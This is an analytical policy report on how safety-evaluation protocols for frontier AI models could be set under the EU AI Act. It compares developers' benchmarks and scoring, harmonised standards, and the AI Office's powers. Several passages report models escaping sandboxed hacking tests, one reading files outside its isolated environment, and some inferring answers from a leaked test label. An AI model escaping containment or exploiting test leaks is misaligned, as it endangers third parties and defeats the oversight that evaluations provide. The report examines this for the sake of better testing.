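One company document may serve several legal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a "Frontier Compliance Framework" that covers both the Californian law and the EU Code. If other developers do the same, the stricter regime will probably determine what they write.

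Developers can also borrow thresholds from one another, as in METR's example framework for an imaginary developer. METR notes there that the makers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each took precautions because their models might have reached a dangerous level of chemical or biological ability. The framework then presumes that any model with similar benchmark results has reached that level too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. Practice could become a standard this way without anybody writing one. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe these risk levels, so another developer could set different ones.

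### What developers run now

OpenAI and Anthropic published the system cards for Astra and the two Claude versions within two days of each other in early September 2026. The table sorts the tests they name for three kinds of risk.

| Risk | In both cards | Also in OpenAI's card | Also in Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | Public: SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench. Private: Sandbox Bench, a refreshed ExploitBench, supervised attacks on real software. Outside firm (Irregular): FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench, Atomic Challenges | OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 |
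| Biology and chemistry | AAV capsid packaging prediction | From outside groups: virology troubleshooting, ProtocolQA (adapted). Private: a tacit-knowledge test, TroubleshootingBench, three prediction tests on unpublished laboratory data | Human-run tests, RNA sequence modelling and design |
| AI research | None by name | Private: Internal Research Debugging, KernelGen 1P. Built on public material: NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised | CoBench, internal measures of how far the model speeds up research |

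At least three tests appear in both cards. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each one. ExploitGym has 869 such tasks across a range of software and gives no credit for partial progress. The AAV test is a rough proxy for skill in designing viruses, and asks the model to predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly.

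Companies that run the same benchmark may not follow the same protocol. On ExploitBench, OpenAI scores each flaw by combining everything the model achieved across five attempts, and it has changed both the scoring and its own software since its previous card. On SEC-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably determine whether a model had exploited the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to check and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. Until other companies adopt the fix, their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic generally takes its figures for rival models from those developers' own results or from public leaderboards, so its comparisons can include scores produced under different protocols.

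The private tests are often more informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and OpenAI suspects that memorisation inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built its own edition of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

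Outsiders have the least information to work with in AI research. KernelGen 1P tests whether a model can write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, and the debugging test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, of which Astra solved 78%. Both are probably closer than any public question set to the real worry that models could speed up their own development. But nobody outside the company could repeat them without its cooperation. The AI Office could ask for the material, but other developers could not use the tests as a common method.

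Google DeepMind may write much less about a smaller model than about a large one. For the large Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate safety document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), under a framework that covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, which covers a smaller model, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for further detail on known limitations and acceptable use.

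Frequent releases make such short cuts tempting. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. The gaps are 17 and 14 working days, both shorter than the 20 the Code gives as an example of enough time for an evaluation. At that pace, a developer has to overlap its evaluations or rely on results for an earlier model.

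### How far practice agrees

Developers' practice can set the standard only if most developers share it. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for shared practice by searching the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

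This is evidence against the complaint that the Code's drafters invented their demands, since companies had already written about most of them. It is weaker evidence of a common standard, because five companies out of more than a dozen can be a minority, and a company can promise rigorous testing in a framework and then test badly. The study also concerns a draft of the Code, and Stelling and colleagues say they do not assess legal compliance.

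Developers agree less on how to run the tests. The Future of Life Institute found that three of the eight developers it compared in November 2025 reported how they elicited their models' abilities: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it entered "Not Mentioned". These five may have done some elicitation without reporting it, but regulators and competitors can't copy their methods without a description.

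Even the three developers that reported their methods allowed different numbers of attempts. Anthropic published some virology results that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, OpenAI used 12 attempts in its hacking tests, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its own. A model that solves a task one time in ten would get credit for it 41% of the time with five attempts and 72% with 12, so two companies could report very different scores for equally capable models.

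Developers also differ in what they test. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one developer that used eight challenges to measure four hacking skills, from reconnaissance to avoiding detection, and another whose tests included knowledge of Metasploit, a common hacking toolkit.

Companies disagree about which risks to examine. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's risk policy also covers biology, chemistry and hacking, but its third category is AI self-improvement, and it omits manipulation. Anthropic tested for manipulation but classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets.

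A defender of developers' practice could fairly reply that some variety in method is healthy, because companies with different products face different threats and nobody yet knows which method is best. This does not excuse companies that fail to report their methods, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats capability assessments as a core part of any framework.

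### Choosing and dropping tests

A company that chooses its own tests can also drop them. In the Astra card, OpenAI retires three hacking evaluations and two biological ones, and says it may retire two more. Retiring the hacking evaluations did not make Astra look safer, because OpenAI still gave it the most serious rating for hacking.

The effect in biology is less clear. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and compares each score with a threshold based on experts' performance. Astra exceeded the threshold on three tests, including the two that OpenAI may retire as saturated. Without those two, Astra would be above the threshold on one test and below it on the other, which is much weaker evidence of danger.

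The result of one of those two tests also depends on a small choice about how to score refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, a raw score of 63%. It refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra from outside, leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests. Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, by that rule. The model is therefore below the threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two. OpenAI based its decision on the most cautious of the three scores, but other companies are not required to do the same.

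Some tests should be dropped. OpenAI previously used a protein-binding test to help judge whether a model could assist experts with new biological threats. In each task the model received five candidate proteins, exactly one of which worked, but it was not supposed to know how many worked. Some earlier versions of the model worked this out because a label in the test software contained "single_true". Astra scored 0% and its predecessor 7.6%, against a danger threshold of 30%. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. If the score is the share of tasks answered correctly, both models did worse than guessing, so their low scores were poor evidence that they lacked the skill.

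OpenAI found the leaked label by reading the models' transcripts, and it published the test's results a final time with an explanation of what was wrong. Such disclosure is the best reply to the charge of cherry-picking, because a developer may replace a test if outsiders can see the old result, the new result and the reason for the change. OpenAI was also open about the uncertainty of the replacements. It calls their thresholds preliminary and says it set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

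A developer with more discretion could decide not to publish a safety report at all. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report because it was "not a frontier model". Google told the magazine that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. EU law has since removed part of that discretion for models with systemic risk, which developers must evaluate whether or not they consider them to be at the frontier.

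### When a test reaches the outside world

In the summer of 2026, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The models were supposed to attack practice targets in isolation, but mistakes in how the tests were set up gave them outside access.

Before that summer, a description of a hacking test typically covered the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. The incidents are a strong reason to describe containment too, meaning what the model can reach, who checked this before the run, and who can stop it. Poor containment can distort the score as well as harm third parties, since a model that gets onto the internet may find the answers there.

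OpenAI ran ExploitGym for the Astra card in an updated version that stays offline throughout and prevents the model from installing extra software. These restrictions make escape harder, but they also change what the test measures, so scores are not directly comparable with those from a connected version. They also conflict somewhat with the Code's requirement to match the means of a real attacker, who would have internet access. OpenAI accepted more risk in its browser test, where it allowed web access under expert supervision.

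Developers can say in their defence that they reacted quickly, but this answers only part of the objection. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation and paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the greater uncertainty after the incidents. However, several leading companies had accepted arrangements that did not contain their models, and a rule based on their common practice would have approved those arrangements until they failed.

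A regulator could also set containment rules in advance without fixing the choice of benchmark, for instance by requiring someone to check the test environment for ways the model could escape before each run. Such rules would have to cover outside testers too. While an external partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

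## The view that formal standards bodies should write the protocols

Proponents of this view want the protocols to come from formal standards bodies, such as ISO and its European counterparts, whose expert committees agree on a text under published rules. In most industries, engineers would look in a technical standard for a rule such as checking the test environment before each run. The legislators behind the AI Act expected standards for general-purpose models too, since Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard exists.

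### The case for a standard

The main attraction is the legal certainty of the presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission, shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. A standard would also help the AI Office. Developers currently allow anything from 5 to 50 attempts per task, so the Office has to judge each arrangement separately. With a shared method, it could compare results directly and spend its time checking whether companies had followed the method.

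The procedure also limits what any one company can do. OpenAI changed its scoring of ExploitBench between two system cards without needing anyone's agreement, whereas a standards committee can change a scoring rule only after national bodies from across Europe have commented on a full draft and voted on it.

Countries can also share standards. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and the European standards body CEN, Europe can adopt an international standard in full. If Europe and Singapore used the same protocol, a developer could test a model once and report the result in both places.

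### From Article 40 to the Official Journal

The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* applies the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. It also obliges the Commission to request standards "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models. It is unclear whether "as applicable" lets the Commission decide when, or even whether, to request a standard for Article 55.

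Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, divide the process into six steps, beginning with a request from the Commission that lists the legal provisions the standards should cover and sets a deadline. The standards bodies may refuse but usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, then draft the AI standards through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who receive no pay from CEN or CENELEC and must reach consensus before a draft can move on. European Commission officials also attend. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials had registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early,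 but they do not draft or vote.

In the third step, the enquiry, each national body collects comments in its country and votes on the complete draft. If two countries want opposite changes, the experts can find a compromise, reject a comment or cut the disputed passage. Cutting makes agreement easier, but the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. If the draft then passes a formal vote, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a standard.

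A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed whether it matches the law and the Commission's request, and has cited it in the Official Journal. Even then, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission plans to use an existing checklist for this assessment. Its criteria that tests should be reproducible and that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices would suit model evaluation well. A more problematic criterion is that requirements should concern the product and its properties, not the competence or resources of the company. The Code's most concrete provisions on evaluation concern competence and resources, since they cover the testers' qualifications, their computing power and the 20 business days. If the Commission applied the checklist strictly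 to a standard for Article 55, the drafters might have to leave these provisions out, and a provider could then comply fully with an inexperienced team and too little time. The Commission can hardly be that strict everywhere, though, because the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a feature of the company rather than the product.

Article 41 lets the Commission bypass the committees by writing "common specifications" itself. Pouget and colleagues describe these as official guidance until the standards are ready. But under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, the Commission can do this only if it has already requested a standard and the bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate one. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", but might issue guidance to fill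 the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

### What the Commission has requested

The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one from 2023. It lists ten areas, all concerning high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In May 2026 the Commission's FAQ still described the standards under development as covering only high-risk systems.

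The Commission seems to have left out general-purpose models deliberately. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code of Practice before starting work on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

No request for general-purpose models appears to have followed by July 2026. AI and the data economy are one of five priorities in the Commission's 2026 standardisation programme, but CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission's Annual Union Work Programme 2026* (2026) gives no sign of work on these models. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but none of the major titles it lists concerns general-purpose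 models.

Waiting makes some sense, because the Commission could not enforce the rules on these models until August 2026, and there has been little time to find out which parts of the Code work. But it also means no provider can yet use a standard to gain a presumption of conformity with Article 55. The Commission cannot use Article 41 either, because it must first request a standard and has not done so.

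### What the international bodies offer

A provider could still follow an international standard voluntarily. ISO and IEC have a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, which had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organisation set up a system for managing its AI work. An auditor can check whether the system exists and whether staff follow it. This is useful, but a company with a good management system could still run a hacking test with a harness that stops after 30 turns. The Commission decided that the standard did not meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because its aims and its idea of risk differ from the Act's.

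JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, a European quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) describes the standard as intended mainly for companies that sell or use high-risk systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company organises its work.

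The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI. An evaluator who followed it would start from the risks, choose types of test to match them, and document the work using standard templates. Part 2 covers tests of data quality and of models. It defines expert systems, classification models and neural networks, but not generative AI, benchmarks or elicitation, which suggests that the drafters had mainly older kinds of AI in mind. The series also has a part on verification and validation, and another that gives technology-neutral guidance on red-teaming.

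Part 8 is the closest to what Article 55 requires. It is meant to cover the assessment of text-to-text generative AI systems, including their safety, along with red-teaming, the analysis of results and documentation. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 considered the proposal at a meeting there in April 2026. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The work is intended to make results easier to reproduce and compare, and it builds on Singapore's own testing tools, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*.

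Part 8 is still at an early stage. It was a proposal in June 2025, and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as a new project, with a first draft from the working group. Its scope may also be too narrow for frontier models, because a standard for text-to-text systems might not cover agent tasks such as Fifty Locks.

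SC 42 has also prepared a report on benchmarking, ISO/IEC TR 42106, which ISO/IEC listed as under publication in early 2026. The stated aim of the draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) is to examine whether it is feasible to grade benchmarks by an AI system's complexity and where people use it. The report does not contain a benchmark.

ETSI, the third European standards body, has a supporting role. The Commission addressed its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC, and asked them to take account of ETSI's work on cybersecurity, on particular sectors or uses, and on testing and validating high-risk systems. That work may help a hospital or a bank to secure and test its own AI system, but it is not a protocol for testing whether a frontier model could attack one.

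IEEE, the international engineering association, publishes the 29119 software-testing series jointly with ISO and IEC. The series covers test processes, documentation and test design techniques, and is meant for any organisation and any software. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also cites IEEE 7000, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during system design.

| Document | Stage | What it gives an evaluator |
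|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | A way to manage AI work |
| EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026 | A quality management system, mainly for high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published in November 2025 | A way to plan and document tests, with types of test to choose from |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Early draft in June 2026 | Possibly methods to run, for text systems |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Under publication in early 2026 | An overview of ideas about benchmarking |
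| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 | Published | General software-testing processes and techniques |
| IEEE 7000 | Published in 2021 | A design process |

Judging by their scopes, none of these documents specifies which tasks to use in a test for hacking or biological risk, or how much elicitation is enough. A provider could use several of them to run an orderly evaluation, but would still have to choose which evaluation to run.

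### Delay

The most common complaint about the standards route is that it is slow. The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission then adopted a replacement request less than ten weeks before its deadline of 31 August 2025. According to slides from JTC 21, published in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the new deadline was August 2026.

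In the same slides, the committee explains that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that building consensus among so many interests takes time, and that many of its experts are new to drafting. CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one measure, in which a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group can work faster, but fewer people have a say in the wording.

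EN 18286 arrived more than three years after the first request. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models at the end of 2026 and the work took as long, CEN and CENELEC would publish it in early 2030, and the Commission would still have to review it.

A second round could well be quicker. The Commission made its first request more than a year before the final AI Act appeared, so the drafters were working towards a law that was still changing. The drafters of a standard for Article 55 would have a finished law and could start from the text of the Code. But even if they took half as long, that would still be a long time compared with the useful life of many benchmarks.

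### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. The letter announcing it, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the drafters must make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

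The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group circulated in March 2025, and the results are on an online platform that requires a login. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's member list does not show members' employers. Outsiders therefore cannot verify whether industry dominates the committee or is in the minority.

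A headcount would not measure influence, because an expert whose employer pays for several days of drafting a week can shape a text more than a volunteer who attends once a month. The EU tries to reduce this imbalance with grants. It gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. Some of the groups it funds also have influence in JTC 21. For example, Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management.

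The complainant proposed that JTC 21 adopt rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That defence is reasonable for high-risk systems, which many different kinds of company make. It is less convincing for Article 55, which binds only a few companies, because those companies would be helping to write the tests that their own models must undergo. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code while providers contributed, which shows that a compromise is possible.

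The secrecy is harder to defend than the presence of industry. The CEN-CENELEC code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for without consent. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that anyone can comment on a complete draft during the enquiry. Public comment lets outsiders challenge the result. But if a draft protocol required five runs per task, an academic could argue for ten without knowing whether the committee had chosen five for statistical reasons or because a company had complained about the cost.

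In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the drafting and tries to include different groups, but said that transparency remained an unresolved issue. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open. The Ombudsman has not yet published an outcome, and the inquiry remains open.

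### Can consensus reach the state of the art?

An open and balanced committee might still agree on outdated methods. The 2025 request repeats the ISO/IEC definition of the state of the art, which emphasises consolidated findings, and adds that the state of the art need not include the latest research if it is still experimental. The Code's definition is more demanding.

If the Commission used the same definition in a request for general-purpose models, a provider could gain legal protection by abandoning the more advanced methods that the Code requires and adopting the more settled ones in the standard. The Commission could avoid this by writing a new definition, since the present request concerns high-risk systems and Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. But the national bodies would still have to agree on the text, and removing whatever is new and disputed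 is often the easiest way to win a vote.

Precise limits will also be hard to set. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where decades of experience allow experts to set a limit for lead in parts per million. They think the drafters of the high-risk standards are unlikely to find similar numbers, and that following those standards will require expert judgement. Frontier models have an even shorter history to draw on.

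Formal standards are also unsuitable for holding test tasks that need to stay secret. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. If a standard included the tasks for a hacking test, those tasks would probably end up in the training data of later models. The standard can set out how to build and run the test, but the tasks have to be kept elsewhere.

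A committee could still standardise the slower-changing parts of an evaluation, such as reporting, containment checks and the calculation of uncertainty. The statistical methods are decades old, and a national body would have little reason to vote against them. For elicitation, the committee could borrow the Code's rule about matching realistic attackers. This would give a provider less certainty than a fixed procedure, because the AI Office could still argue that the provider had underestimated the attacker.

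## The view that the EU AI Office should define the protocols

The AI Office can publish guidance without a vote of national standards bodies, so on this view it should tell providers which evaluation methods it accepts, at least until a harmonised standard exists. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter come close to this position. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Office to keep supplementing the Code with guidance on how to comply as the technology changes.

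### The case for the Office

The Office has to judge evaluations anyway. To object to a weak hacking test, it must first decide what a good one looks like, and a provider would rather know that before running the test.

The Office also has evidence that nobody else has, because signatories send it their full Model Reports, which are not public. Suppose six companies report hacking tests on similar models, and the two that gave their models a password-guessing program got scores twice as high as the other four. The Office could conclude that tests without such a program understate what models can do. None of the companies could, because each sees only its own report in full.

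This advantage has limits. Confidentiality rules would oblige the Office to turn what it learned into a general instruction, such as "give the model the tools a likely attacker would have", without revealing whose test it came from. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, do not owe the Office a Model Report, although it can demand documents from them.

Guidance is also quicker to produce than a standard. The quality management standard EN 18286 took more than three years, whereas the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared 15 months after the Code. It interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. It does not cover evaluation methods, but the Office could publish similar guidance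 on Appendix 3, the Code's evaluation appendix. Fifteen months is still slow for a field in which OpenAI can retire several tests in one system card.

### What each power can settle

The AI Act gives some powers to the Office and others to the Commission, of which the Office is part. None of these powers directly lets the Office write the protocols that Article 55 requires, though several come close.

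#### The Code

The European Commission says the Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. The Office may also propose a streamlined process for updates. A revised Appendix 3 could set a minimum number of runs or list acceptable harnesses. But companies sign a particular text, so the Commission would have to invite them to sign the new one. They can also withdraw at any time, so the Office could lose some signatories and their Model Reports if an update is demanding.

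Article 56 also allows common rules to replace an inadequate code, but the European Commission has already accepted this Code as adequate. The 2024 version of the Act allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, but the Commission still describes this Code as voluntary.

#### Guidelines

Guidelines are the Office's most flexible tool. In the Code's ninth recital, signatories recognise that the safety chapter must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore issue guidelines explaining what a "state-of-the-art" evaluation involves, and signatories would have to interpret the Code accordingly, without signing anything new.

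Such guidance would give providers some protection, because EU courts expect the Commission to give good reasons for departing from its published guidelines. It would not bind the Court of Justice or create a presumption of conformity.

#### Benchmarks for classification

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the computing threshold and supplement the benchmarks used to classify models. It does so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. This is the clearest power to put a benchmark into binding law, but it concerns which models the rules cover, not how providers must test them. If a delegated act used Fifty Locks to identify the most capable models, a provider could still choose another hacking test for Article 55.

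The Commission's power to raise the threshold could help indirectly by keeping the Office's workload manageable. The Code's chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the current threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. With a higher threshold, the Office would have fewer evaluations to judge and could examine each more closely.

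#### The Scientific Panel

Article 68 tasks the panel of independent experts with helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose models, including benchmarks. This mandate comes closer than any other in the Act to filling the gap in Article 55. But the panel only advises, so a provider could ignore a recommendation of, say, ten runs per lock until the Office adopted it in guidance or relied on it in a case.

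#### The Office's own tests

The Office can also test a model itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows this, after consultation with the AI Board, if the provider's documents are insufficient to establish compliance or if the Office is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

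The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider can't offer a connection too slow for testing. These powers would give the Commission much more access than outside testers of Astra had.

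The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, usually through an open call or from a standing list compiled through one. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The provider can object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

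The regulation covers access at length but does not prescribe an evaluation method. It does not name a benchmark, set a number of runs or fix a scoring rule, so the Office could run Fifty Locks with a turn limit of 30 or 300.

Under one clause, the Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The Office could then run Fifty Locks without the provider learning the tasks and training its next model on them. A harmonised standard can hardly keep tasks secret, because it has to be public. But a provider cannot follow a protocol it has never seen, so the Office would have to publish its procedure and keep only the fifty servers secret.

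#### Fines and binding commitments

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If the case concerned a poor evaluation, the final decision would have to explain what was wrong with it. This could be the first official ruling on the meaning of "state of the art" in Article 55, and the Court of Justice could review it. However, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and longer if it takes investigative steps in the meantime, so the ruling might concern a test no longer in use. The ruling would also mainly establish what is inadequate. Other companies would learn, for instance, that a limit of 30 turns was too low,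 but not necessarily which limit was high enough.

The Commission could also use commitments to establish what providers should do. A provider under investigation can offer to change its practice, for instance by letting models run in evaluations until they stop making progress, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The commitment would bind only that company, but competitors would probably follow it if the Commission published it.

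In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding of infringement. This may prevent harm while the Commission investigates, but it does not define a good test.

### What the Office has produced

The Office began by developing a Network of Evaluators from a December 2024 workshop on model evaluation and risk management, in which more than 70 organisations took part. The network includes research institutions, companies and public bodies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the network was helping to define how models with systemic risk should be evaluated, and that the Commission might also use it to draw up a shortlist of qualified reviewers.

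The plan for the next workshop, on 28 April 2025, was more ambitious. According to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, the Danish version of the announcement, organisations could submit their own evaluations for independent reviewers to assess against qualitative criteria. Participants would then discuss the criteria themselves, and a summary would show where existing evaluations met or fell short of them. This is a sensible way to develop a protocol because it tries the criteria on real evaluations before anyone makes them compulsory.

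In a second line of work, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. It released six of their studies in October 2025. One examines the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk. Judging by their titles, the other five mainly concern which models the rules should cover, based on measures such as training compute, capabilities and how widely people use a model. The work informed the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the rules. The Commission needed to settle the scope first, but doing so left less effort for working out how to test models.

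Since the Code came into use, the Office has also chaired a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how data on the use of a released model can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which address cases where a company considers advancing its own models because a competitor is deploying potentially unsafe ones. The Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

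Those clauses affect what happens after a model fails a test. If a company can proceed anyway by pointing to a reckless competitor, even an excellent protocol will not keep a dangerous model off the market. CADE's account does not mention any discussion of benchmarks or elicitation.

The Office is also looking for practical help. Besides the Commission's tender for help with testing AI agents, its *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on "embedded" evaluations, presumably carried out by people working inside the developer. The Commission's report on a separate workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, discusses who should count as an evaluator.

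As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have named any benchmark, harness or other tool as state of the art. It has worked on criteria, access and responsibilities, and providers still choose the tests.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office made its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August.

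More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission sent separate requests about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, how they monitor released models, and how they prevent theft. It did not write to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

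The documents were titled "Simple request for information", although Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. According to Euractiv, companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not responding. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation.

The question about outside evaluators comes the closest of these to testing evaluation quality. The Office could compare the answers with the Code's rules on access for outside evaluators, then publish what it considers adequate without naming any company.

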